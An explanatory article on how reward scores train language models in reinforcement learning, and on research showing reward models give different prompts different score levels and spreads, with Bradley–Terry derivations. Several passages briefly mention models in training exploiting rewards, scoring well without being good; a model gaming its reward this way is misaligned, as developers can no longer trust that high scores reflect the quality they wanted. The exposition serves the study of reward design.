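# Why reward scores differ across kinds of prompts, and what this does to reinforcement learning of language models

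## What is a reward score, and how does it train a language model?

A reward score is a number that grades one response by a language model to one prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scoring system grades them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers do this in a phase called post-training, after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to follow instructions by imitating examples. The best-known variety, reinforcement learning from human feedback, drew wide attention with the release of ChatGPT.

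A single training run can now include many kinds of request, such as writing a poem, answering a factual question, refusing a dangerous request and fixing a program. One optimizer uses the scores for all of them to update the same set of weights, even though a 7 for a poem may not mean the same thing as a 7 for a program.

The setting is simpler than the one in which reinforcement learning grew up. A program that learns a video game takes thousands of actions, and each one changes what comes next. With a language model, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, sets out, the prompt is the whole situation, the complete response counts as one action, and a single reward arrives at the end. (Long tasks with tools, where the model acts over many turns, look more like the older picture.)

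### One training step

SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent run that trained a Korean model with 688 billion parameters. At each step, the trainer draws 80 prompts and the model writes 16 responses to each, for 1,280 in all. The model chooses words with some randomness, so the responses differ. A scoring system gives each response a numerical reward based on the response and its prompt. The trainer then subtracts a *baseline*, such as the average reward of the 16 responses to that prompt, to get the response's *advantage*. The optimizer changes the model's weights slightly to make responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, and the next step starts from the changed model. The whole run used roughly 100,000 prompts, or about 1,250 steps. Other runs are much smaller. *CogEvol* (2026), a project that trains models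 to produce slides and interactive pages for students, uses eight prompts at a time with eight responses each.

In symbols, let *x* be the prompt, *y* the response and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives that response. The update follows the *policy gradient*:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

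Here *J* is the expected reward and *A* is the advantage. The gradient of the log-probability is a direction in the space of weights that makes this response more probable. The advantage is a number that multiplies this gradient. Training moves the weights along the gradient if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction moves them further. For the same response, an advantage of 2 moves the weights four times as far as an advantage of 0.5. Since a response is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and in the simpler methods the same *A* multiplies every token's gradient.

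The formula comes from differentiating the expected reward. For a given prompt, the expected reward is the sum, over all possible responses, of each response's probability times its reward. Only the probabilities depend on the model's weights, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. So the gradient of the expected reward is the average of the reward times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the model's own responses, and sampling responses from the model gives an estimate of it.

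That derivation uses the raw reward without a baseline, which works in principle but is very noisy in practice. If two responses score 7 and 8, the optimizer pushes both up because both scores are positive, and it pushes the better one slightly harder. Over an enormous number of samples, the model would still learn to favor the better response, because probabilities sum to one and what one response gains the others lose. Over 16 samples, the result depends a lot on which responses happened to be sampled. Subtracting a baseline of 7.5 gives advantages of −0.5 and +0.5, so the optimizer pushes the worse response down and the better one up.

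Subtracting a baseline is legitimate because it leaves the average update where it was. For any value *b* that does not depend on the response,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The baseline therefore changes the noise in the update but not its expected direction, so developers can choose it freely. Lambert lists the average over the whole batch and a moving average over recent batches as the simplest options. Some developers compute a separate baseline for each prompt.

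### The KL penalty

Rewards stand in for what developers actually want, and an optimizer that pursues the stand-in hard enough will find responses that score well without being good. The starting model also has abilities worth keeping. The standard protection is a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving the model's probabilities away from those of a frozen copy taken before training. With the penalty, the objective becomes

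$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where *r* is the reward and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the frozen copy. The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one. It is zero when nothing has changed. A response that has become ten times as probable as it used to be contributes the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, and with beta at 0.1 it has to earn an extra 0.23 of reward to pay for the move. Beta is in effect an exchange rate between reward and distance.

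The penalty is less common than it was. Lambert notes that many developers who adopted this method for training on reasoning problems dropped the penalty. SK Telecom's run doesn't use one, while *CogEvol* uses one with a beta of 0.001.

### PPO and GRPO

Two algorithms are common, and the main difference between them here is where the baseline comes from. The older one, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network alongside the language model, usually another copy of a language model, to predict at every token how much reward the response will end up with. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematics, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their mean score as the baseline, so it doesn't need a second network.

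Suppose a model solves a maths problem one time in four, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under PPO, a well-trained predictor starts at 0.25 and moves up or down as the model writes its response, so different tokens can receive different advantages. Under GRPO, the trainer might sample 16 responses, find four correct, and compute a mean of 0.25. Each token of a correct response then gets an advantage of 0.75, and each token of a wrong one gets −0.25. GRPO saves the memory that a second network would occupy as the predictor and avoids the difficulty of training it, but it needs many responses to every prompt.

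The group mean does not strictly meet the condition on baselines, because it includes the score of the response being judged. The effect is small, since Lambert shows that leaving each response out of its own baseline only multiplies every advantage by *G*/(*G* − 1), where *G* is the size of the group. For a group of 16, that is 16/15. The original GRPO also divides the difference between each score and the mean by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a step that some later versions drop. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the model of that name, gives an objective for tool-using tasks that subtracts the prompt's mean reward from each reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

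Both algorithms also limit how far one batch can move the model. They track the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it, and stop pushing once the ratio has passed a set margin in the desired direction. With a margin of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once it is 20 per cent more probable. This limit doesn't cap the advantage, which can be as large as the scores make it.

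### Where the scores come from

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers three types of scoring system: trained reward models, judgments by a language model, and rule-based checks.

A *reward model* is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number instead of text. To train it, someone compares two responses to the same prompt, and training pushes the score of the preferred response above the score of the other. Lambert points out that this training uses only the difference between the two scores. A *language-model judge* needs no such training. Developers give a general-purpose model a rubric (a written list of criteria), the model marks the response on each criterion, and a program combines the marks into one score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this method as appealing because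 it extends to tasks with no right answer, but strongly dependent on how good the judge is.

A *verifiable reward* comes from a check, such as a unit test on a program or a comparison with a known answer. These checks are mostly reliable for correctness, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* observes that they don't determine what score a correct answer should get. Many developers add a second reward term for putting the answer in the required format, and then the top score is no longer 1.

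Each of these methods has drawbacks, so developers combine them. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), preference-trained models apply broadly but can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check. According to *GLM-5*, trained reward models give steady scores efficiently but are easier for the model in training to exploit, while judges are harder to exploit but noisier. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), rule-based checkers score logic, instruction following and code. A reward model trained on preference pairs compares answers to open-ended prompts with a fixed reference answer, and a judge uses a rubric to mark research reports criterion by criterion.

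The SK Telecom run fits the scoring to the prompt more closely. Rules check whether responses follow instructions about format and length. For general requests, a judge sorts the prompt into one of six kinds of task, including factual questions, coding and creative writing, and then marks the response against a rubric written for that kind. Another judge rates responses to hostile prompts along nine safety dimensions. *CogEvol*, which deals with a different setting, treats each version of a reward as having its own scale, so its developers re-score every model they want to compare whenever they change the reward. A training run that mixes kinds of prompts puts scores from several scales into the same update.

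Developers disagree about whether to mix domains in reinforcement learning. SK Telecom found that training one capability at a time often led the model to exploit that capability's reward while getting worse at everything else, so it trained several together. *GLM-5* reports stable gains from mixing four domains in roughly equal parts. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek instead trained a separate specialist for each domain, then trained a single model to match the specialists' output probabilities. This entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its earlier pipeline. Separate training avoids mixing scores from different domains, though scores can still differ across prompts within a domain.

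### Level and spread

Scores can differ between prompts in level and in spread. A prompt's *level* is the average score of its responses, and its *spread* is the standard deviation of those scores. The invented example below has four responses to each of two prompts.

| Prompt | Scores | Level | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a four-line poem about a lighthouse | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Which planet is closest to the Sun? | 7.5, 7.5, 8.5, 8.5 | 8 | 0.5 |

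The poems' scores are lower on average and more spread out, and either difference can be removed without changing the other. Adding four points to every poem's score would make both averages 8, but the poems' scores would still have four times the spread. Changing the poems' scores to 3.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 4.5 would make the spreads equal, but the averages would still differ by four points.

Prompts can still differ in level and spread when all scores are put on one range. *AgentOmnia* (2026), which trains models for tool-using tasks, converts both rule-check and rubric results to 0 or 1. A prompt that the model gets right half the time then has a level of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5, while one that it gets right nine times in ten has a level of 0.9 and a spread of 0.3. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a judge whose scores run from 5 to 25, and scales a pass-or-fail check to 0 or 25 to match. If half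 the responses pass, the check has a spread of 12.5. If the judge's scores for a prompt all fall between 15 and 20, their spread cannot exceed 2.5.

The effect of these scores on training depends on the baseline. In the lighthouse example, if the baseline is each prompt's own mean, the better poems get an advantage of 2 and the better answers about the planet get 0.5. If it is the mean of all eight scores, which is 6, the better poems get 0, the worse poems get −4, and all the answers about the planet get positive advantages, including the weaker ones. The result about baselines implies that the distortion from using the shared mean averages out over enough samples. But a real run has a limited number of samples, and the result does not cover other parts of the run, such as the KL penalty and the limit on each batch.

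A *prompt type* is a class of requests, such as creative requests, factual questions, coding tasks or requests the model should refuse. When one model learns from several types at once, their scores can differ in level, spread or both. Which of these differences change what the model learns, and which types gain or lose as a result?

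## Do reward models score different kinds of prompts on different scales?

The scores in the lighthouse example were invented, but real reward models also give some prompts much higher average scores than others. In one large comparison, average human ratings of the same responses were almost the same across prompts. Most measurements compare individual prompts, so it is less clear whether the gaps follow broad types of prompt, such as creative writing or code.

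### Splitting the variation

To find out how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts, a researcher scores several responses to each prompt and splits the variance (the square of the standard deviation) into two parts. One part is the variance of the prompts' levels. The other is the variance among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The *between-prompt share* is the first part divided by the total:

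$$S = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The share is 0 when all prompts have the same level, and 1 when all responses to a prompt get the same score and scores differ only between prompts.

The table below repeats the lighthouse scores and adds invented human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, of the same eight responses.

| Prompt | Reward scores | Human ratings |
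|---|---|---|
| Write a four-line poem about a lighthouse | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 1, 1, 3, 3 |
| Which planet is closest to the Sun? | 7.5, 7.5, 8.5, 8.5 | 2, 2, 3, 3 |

The reward levels are 4 and 8, each 2 away from the overall mean of 6, so the variance between prompts is 4. The spreads are 2 and 0.5, so the variances within prompts are 4 and 0.25, which average 2.125. The between-prompt share of the total variance is 4/6.125, or 0.65. For the human ratings, the levels are 2 and 2.5, so the variance between prompts is 0.0625. The average variance within prompts is 0.625, so the between-prompt share is 0.0625/0.6875, or 0.09. The raters and the reward model agree about which poems and which answers are better, but differences between the prompts account for about two-thirds of the variance in the reward model's scores and less than a tenth of the variance in the raters' scores.

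The human ratings matter because a high share can reflect real differences in quality. If the answers about the planet are better than the poems, a good reward model should give them a higher average score. The scales are mismatched when the reward model's average scores differ between kinds of prompts but the quality of the responses doesn't.

With only a few responses per prompt, average scores differ between prompts by chance, even if every prompt has the same underlying level. Researchers therefore subtract the variation they would expect from chance. The corrected figure, called an intraclass correlation, can fall slightly below zero when the averages differ less than chance would predict.

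### Shares in real reward models

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured the share on two public datasets in which people had rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. It used 519 prompts from HelpSteer2, with two responses each, and 378 from the older HelpSteer, with four responses each. Each HelpSteer2 rating is the average of three people's marks, while each HelpSteer rating comes from one person. The main tests used six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on pairs of responses and three on numerical ratings.

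| Scorer | Trained on | Share on HelpSteer2 | Share on HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | ratings | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | pairs | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | ratings | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | pairs | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | pairs | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Human ratings | | −0.01 | 0.26 |

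On HelpSteer2, between a third and two-thirds of the variation in reward models' scores lies between prompts, while essentially none of the variation in raters' scores does. On HelpSteer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested eighteen scorers with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, including three open language-model judges. The share of variation between prompts was 0.45 to 0.65 for these scorers and 0.26 for the raters. Commercial judges also have high shares, so the pattern isn't limited to small reward models. Claude Sonnet 5.5's share was 0.46 on HelpSteer2 and 0.60 on HelpSteer, and Claude Haiku 5.5's was 0.50 and 0.55. The models also rank differently on the two datasets. URM has the lowest share of the six on HelpSteer2 but one of the higher ones on HelpSteer. The share therefore depends on the prompts and responses as well as the model.

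The HelpSteer gap is less secure than it looks. When one person rates each response, that person's inconsistency adds variation within prompts and lowers the human share. Correcting for this raises the human figure to somewhere between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable one assumes a single rater to be. At the top of that range, little of the gap is left. There is a second reason for caution. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski converted the six models' scores into predictions of the helpfulness rating, the variance between prompts came to between 0.09 and 0.16 squared rating points, which is less than the raters' own 0.22. (Predictions of this kind vary less than the thing they predict, so this doesn't settle the matter either.)

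The result is stronger on HelpSteer2. Its human share is about zero, so it stays about zero after the correction for unreliable raters, which divides it by a number below 1. In the much larger training portion, with 10,160 prompts, the human share is 0.02. The models' scores still vary clearly between prompts after conversion to predicted ratings, with a variance of 0.13 to 0.19.

People rated HelpSteer2's two responses to each prompt in sequence, and they may have used the scale to contrast the two. That would lower the human share whatever the responses' true quality. However, the same people also rated how complex each response was, and those ratings have a between-prompt share of 0.63. The procedure evidently leaves some differences between prompts intact, although people may still have contrasted the responses on helpfulness in particular.

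A few extreme scores could also inflate a variance, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced the scores with their ranks. For all seventeen scorers they checked this way on HelpSteer2, the share rose or stayed within 0.01 of its old value. However, part of the HelpSteer2 result comes from mixing whole conversations with single requests. For single requests alone, the six reward models' shares fall to between 0.28 and 0.45, while the human share stays near zero.

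### Changing the prompt and keeping the response

Reward scores can differ in level between kinds of prompts because of the prompt text, the responses, or how well the two fit together. Responses to the same prompt resemble each other in topic and format, so a reward model might give them similar scores for reasons that have little to do with the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by scoring the same responses under different prompts.

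One test replaced every prompt with a single generic instruction, such as "Please respond." The share stayed between 0.44 and 0.59 for the six reward models on HelpSteer2, whereas it should have dropped sharply if the text of the prompts alone produced the levels. Responses to the same prompt have enough in common for a reward model to give them similar scores even without the original prompt. Length explains little of this clustering, since removing the part of the original scores that length predicts lowered the shares by at most 0.05.

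However, prompts often had different levels under the generic instruction than under their own text. The correlation between a prompt's two average scores was 0.81 for Tulu-3, but only 0.14 for URM and 0.13 for the older Skywork model. On HelpSteer, the six models' prompt averages correlated with the raters' at 0.40 to 0.58 when the models were given the real prompts, and at −0.03 to 0.15 when they were given the generic one. So the level under the real prompt partly follows quality. This fits another of their results, that subtracting each prompt's level made the reward models worse at picking good responses from a pool covering many prompts.

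In another test they scored each response under four prompts drawn at random from the rest of the dataset. Under these wrong prompts, scores fell by between 1.1 and 3.7 standard deviations. A response's own prompt gave it the highest of the five scores in 88 to 99 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent by chance, so the reward models clearly use the prompt. Even among the wrong prompts, changing the prompt for a fixed response moved its score about as much as swapping in a different response did.

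The simplest explanation, that a reward model adds a constant to every score under a given prompt, is at best partial. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested it by scoring one stock reply, "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help.", under every prompt. If each prompt carried a constant, the stock reply's score would rise and fall with the prompt's level. The correlations between the two ranged from −0.30 for DPA to 0.40 for Tulu-3, though a stock reply is a poor answer to every prompt and so may not behave like a normal response. Random sensitivity to wording also explains little. When each prompt was paraphrased three ways, the variation in a fixed response's score was only 1 to 5 per cent of the total variance.

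One kind of change to a prompt's wording does shift the overall level of scores for identical responses. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a person as Black or white, or as female or male. They chose prompts where this should not affect the answer, such as a request for cooking instructions. A small language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the six models in the table, scored every response under both versions. The analysis kept only responses that the researchers' word-swapping rules left unchanged, so the reward model scored the same text twice.

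| Comparison | Average difference | Average size of difference, ignoring sign | Comparisons in which the white or male prompt scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| White minus Black | +0.243 | 0.508 | 69.0% |
| Male minus female | +0.236 | 0.437 | 73.8% |

The response is identical, so its quality can't explain the difference in scores. The average size of the difference, regardless of direction, is about twice the average shift, so the swap also changes many individual scores in ways that the overall preference for white and male prompts doesn't explain.

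Demir and colleagues then separated a constant shift between prompts from a bonus that a response gets under the prompt it was written for. Responses written for the white version gained 0.33 when the reward model scored them under that version instead of the Black version, while responses written for the Black version gained 0.15 from the same change. For gender, the corresponding gains were 0.38 and 0.09. The average of the two gains is the constant shift, about 0.24 for both race and gender. Half the difference between them is the bonus, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. A baseline computed for each prompt removes the constant shift but not the bonus, which changes which responses score best under each prompt.

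### From single prompts to prompt types

None of this shows that *types* of prompt differ. The between-prompt share could be 0.5 even if creative and factual prompts had the same average score, because all the differences could be between prompts of the same type.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski came closest to comparing kinds of prompts when they split HelpSteer2's single requests into halves. All seventeen scorers gave lower average scores to responses on the longer half of the prompts, by between 0.02 and 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings of the two halves differed by no more than chance could explain. For ten of the seventeen scorers, the gap exceeded the human raters' gap by more than chance could explain. Two splits by topic changed the average score by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

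These effects are small compared with the shares of variance that lie between prompts. When the mean scores of two equal halves differ by *d* standard deviations, the difference accounts for *d*²/4 of the total variance. The largest gap by length therefore accounts for about 4 per cent of the variance, and the gaps by topic for less than 1 per cent. Most of the variation between prompts must lie within the halves. However, splitting a general-purpose dataset in two is a crude test, because each half still mixes many kinds of request, and a wide gap between poems and programs could cancel out.

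A prompt's content partly predicts the average score of its responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski turned each HelpSteer2 prompt into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text) and used it to predict this average. On prompts not used for fitting, the predictions explained between 7 and 31 per cent of the variation in average scores. They also cite Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2026), who predict a prompt's average reward from an embedding to route prompts between models. Average scores could be predictable in this way because they depend on the type of prompt or because they depend on its difficulty.

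A reward model's average score can depend on the text format a prompt asks for. In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 50,000 prompts with responses. Each prompt asks for a text on some theme in one of 20 formats, such as a tech article, an advertisement or a poem. They trained a reward model on preference pairs, starting from Llama-2-7b, and compared its average scores for each format on held-out prompts. Their plot shows a far higher average for tech articles than for the other formats.

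A high average for one format can affect the ranking of responses to other prompts. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, and GPT-4 wrote five responses on the theme in different formats. The reward model scored a tech article (−3.01) slightly above the advertisement the prompt asked for (−3.15), and both well above a personal reflection (−7.50) and a poem (−8.50). But when the prompt asked for a journal entry about a night of stargazing, the tech article scored lowest of the five, at −8.18. A reward model that gives tech articles very high scores when the prompt asks for one doesn't necessarily score them highest on other prompts.

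This is the most direct evidence that different kinds of prompts can get different typical scores, but it is limited. Wang and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ratings of the same responses. They assumed that the formats would have similar average scores without the bias, so some of the gap may exist because the tech articles were better. They tested only one 7-billion-parameter reward model, and all 20 formats were kinds of writing, so the test did not cover factual questions, code or requests that a language model should refuse.

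In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had five reward models and a GPT-4o judge score different ways of responding to queries that a model might have to refuse. They used 45 queries that look harmless, such as a request for classic jokes, and 440 that look harmful. Each query had five responses: a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, a refusal that offers something related, a vague answer without actionable detail ("partial compliance"), and a full answer. They repeated the scoring with an innocent motive added to the query, and again with a malicious one.

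On the harmless-looking queries, a malicious motive reversed the order for most reward models, so that the bare refusal and the refusal with reasons scored best instead of full and partial compliance. On the harmful-looking queries, the models disagreed. QRM-Gemma and a Tulu model ranked the full answer first whatever the motive, while the others ranked it lower. Partial compliance often scored lowest of the four alternatives to a full answer, although people disliked it least. In Zheng and colleagues' survey of 480 people, partial compliance lowered satisfaction by 1.41 points on a seven-point scale compared with a full answer, and a bare refusal lowered it by 3.45.

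These results imply that scores on prompts that should be refused depend heavily on the reward model and on the kinds of response the language model produces. They don't show whether such prompts score higher or lower than other types, because Zheng and colleagues didn't score ordinary creative, factual or coding requests alongside them. The researchers also standardized each reward model's scores to compare the models, which removed the original units.

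Rule-based rewards can have different scales simply because developers choose them. In *REGEN*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a single model on about 140,000 responses selected from the logs of three specialists, which had been trained by reinforcement learning on maths, code and instruction following. In the logs, maths rewards cluster at −1 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones. Code rewards range from 0 to 1 according to the fraction of unit tests that the program passes. Rewards for instruction following, labelled "alignment" in the paper, also range from 0 to 1, according to the fraction of the prompt's checkable constraints that the response meets.

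The maths specialist had trained with a reward of 0 for a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues later changed this to −1 because they wanted to compare their method with one that weights each response by its raw reward, and a weight of 0 would have dropped the wrong answers. The change doubled the spread of rewards on every maths prompt without altering any response. For a problem that the model solves half the time, the spread went from 0.5 to 1, whereas a code prompt, with rewards between 0 and 1, can never have a spread above 0.5. Chen and colleagues dealt with the mismatch by standardizing rewards within each prompt. The resulting advantages for code and instruction following center on zero, while those for maths still form two clumps.

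These studies contain much less evidence about the spread of learned reward models' scores than about their level. The between-prompt share averages the variance within prompts over the whole dataset, so it can't show whether poems have a wider spread than factual answers. Wang and colleagues plot a standard deviation for each format, but it combines the spread on each prompt with differences in level between prompts. The Poolwise data give a hint about the spread of judges' scores. For three open judges marking HelpSteer2 responses from 1 to 5, the most probable mark was 5 for between 55 and 77 per cent of responses. Prompts whose responses nearly all get the top mark have little room for spread, whatever their type.

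A direct test would take creative, factual and coding prompts, plus prompts that should be refused, sample several responses to each, score them all with one reward model, and report the level and spread of scores for each type next to human ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, Wang and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues each did part of this, but none did all of it. Direct measurements support the claim that learned reward models give prompts different score levels, beyond what human ratings of helpfulness justify. The claim that levels differ between these four types is an inference from results on single prompts and writing formats, and the evidence that spread differs between the types is weaker still.

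## Why does reward-model training leave the scales different?

Most reward models learn from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. These comparisons contain no information about how high a prompt's scores should be on average, so training doesn't determine that average. Training does influence the gap between two responses' scores, which should be larger when people agree more consistently on which response is better. People agree more on some prompts than on others, so the size of the gaps also varies between prompts.

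### Nothing in the comparisons fixes the level

The usual training method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. As Lambert sets out, it gives each item a hidden positive strength, and an item's chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of response *y* to prompt *x* is $e^{r(x,y)}$, where *r* is the reward score, the probability that people prefer the first of two responses is

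$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function σ turns a score gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.5 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible, by minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

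averaged over the data, where $y_c$ is the response that people chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected.

Now add to every score an amount *c*(*x*) that depends only on the prompt. The gap becomes

$$\big[r(x,y_c) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_r) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

so the loss stays exactly the same. A reward model could add 5 to every score for a poem and subtract 3 from every score for a program, and no amount of preference data would count against it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, proves this as a proposition and concludes that the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski add that *c* can also depend on anything a prompt's responses have in common, such as their topic. By choosing *c*, one can give the between-prompt share any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Two reward models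 can therefore rank every pair identically and still have shares of 0.05 and 0.95.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) fits Bradley–Terry scores to comparisons among a software agent's attempts at one task. Only the scores' relative values matter later, so it re-centers them after every iteration, which sets the zero point that the comparisons leave undetermined. An ordinary reward model has no such step, so something else must set the level of its scores.

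One likely cause is what the model learns from other prompts. A typical reward model computes its score as $r = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$, where *h* is a long list of numbers that represents the prompt and response inside the network, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. The constant cancels in every comparison, so the loss doesn't change it, but it does change the weights, which affect levels as well as gaps. Suppose people usually prefer the more detailed of two responses. Training then increases the score for whatever in *h* represents detail, so a prompt whose responses are all detailed gets a high level, even though nobody compared it with any other prompt. This account is an inference from the formula, but it would explain why levels partly follow human ratings, and why scores still cluster when every response is scored under the same generic instruction.

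The freedom to choose *c* for each prompt also depends on comparing only responses to the same prompt. If people compared a poem with an answer about a planet, the loss would depend on the difference between the two prompts' values of *c*, and training would have to determine that difference. Developers rarely collect such comparisons, although *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) finds no inherent advantage in keeping both responses to the same prompt.

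Training on numerical ratings does fix the level. Here the reward model tries to match each rating, and the loss is the squared error. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split that error, for the responses to one prompt, into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j - h_j)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2$$

In this formula, $h_j$ is the rating of response *j*, $e_j = r_j - h_j$ is its error, and bars mark averages over the responses. The first part measures errors in the differences between responses, and the second measures the error in the level. In the lighthouse example, raters gave the four poems 1, 1, 3 and 3. A reward model that scored them 5, 5, 7 and 7 would get every difference right, so it would have the same Bradley–Terry loss as one that reproduced the ratings. Its squared error would be 16, all of it from the level.

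This freedom is not the whole explanation. If it were, models trained on ratings would have shares close to the raters' own, but the three in the earlier table have shares on HelpSteer2 that are far above the raters' and overlap with those of the models trained on pairs. Part of the reason may be that regression sets the level only on the prompts in its training data, and the model has to extrapolate to other prompts. The ratings used for training may also differ in level between prompts. URM, which has the lowest share of the three, was trained on HelpSteer2, where ratings barely differ in level between prompts. ArmoRM and DPA, which have higher shares, were trained on data that included the older HelpSteer, where ratings do differ. Regression would produce this order, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

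### Score gaps follow agreement

Unlike the level, the gap between two responses has a definite target. Suppose that a fraction *q* of people prefer the first response. For a gap *g*, the average loss is

$$-q \log \sigma(g) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-g)$$

and it is smallest when σ(*g*) = *q*, which means

$$g = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The gap between the two responses' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the first response. If 60 per cent of people prefer it, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap is 0.41. If 98 per cent do, the odds are 49 to 1 and the gap is 3.9. For two responses, the spread is half the gap.

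| People who prefer the first response | Fitted gap | Spread of the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 98% | 3.89 | 1.95 |

A near-unanimous comparison therefore gets nearly ten times the gap of a 60–40 split. But people can agree on a preference without holding it strongly. If everyone slightly prefers the version of a letter without a typing error, the gap is large. If half the readers love a poem and the other half hate it, the gap between that poem and a dull one may be zero.

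According to Sun and colleagues, the gap measures quality if each response has a true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's biases toward two responses follows the same bell-shaped distribution (a standard logistic) on every prompt. The last assumption matters most for comparing prompts. If one response is better than another by 2 units of true value, but annotators' biases vary four times as widely as assumed, the fitted gap is 2/4, or 0.5. If they vary half as widely, it is 4. In effect, the score is measured in units of annotator disagreement, which can change from prompt to prompt.

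Annotators may also disagree because they are careless. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models annotators who attend to only some of the differences between two responses and otherwise follow habits, such as preferring familiar formats or short answers. It shows that comparisons alone can't separate quality, attention and habit, because different combinations of the three produce the same choices. A small score gap between two long programs could mean that they are about equally good, or that the annotators didn't read them closely.

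### From agreement to prompt types

The log-odds formula suggests which prompt types should have large gaps, though no study has measured this. People who can check an answer should nearly always prefer a correct one to a wrong one, so factual questions and code should get large gaps. Readers should disagree about which of two competent poems is better, so the gap there should be small. For a request that a model should refuse, annotators following a safety policy may agree almost completely that a refusal beats a harmful answer, but split evenly between two differently worded refusals.

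Even if the formula holds exactly, the spread that matters in training also depends on which responses the language model writes. If a fraction *p* of its responses are correct and the gap in score between correct and wrong responses is *g*, the spread is $g\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With a gap of 3.9, the spread is 1.95 when half the answers are correct, 0.85 when 95 per cent are, and 0.39 when 99 per cent are. So a factual question can have a large gap and still have a narrow spread if the model almost never gets it wrong. This could be why the invented answers about the planet closest to the Sun have a spread of 0.5.

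### One label per pair pushes gaps up without limit

The formula needs a value for *q*, but preference data seldom contain one. According to Sun and colleagues, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so a dataset has about half as many comparisons as responses. Each pair therefore looks unanimous, even if a larger group of people would have disagreed about it.

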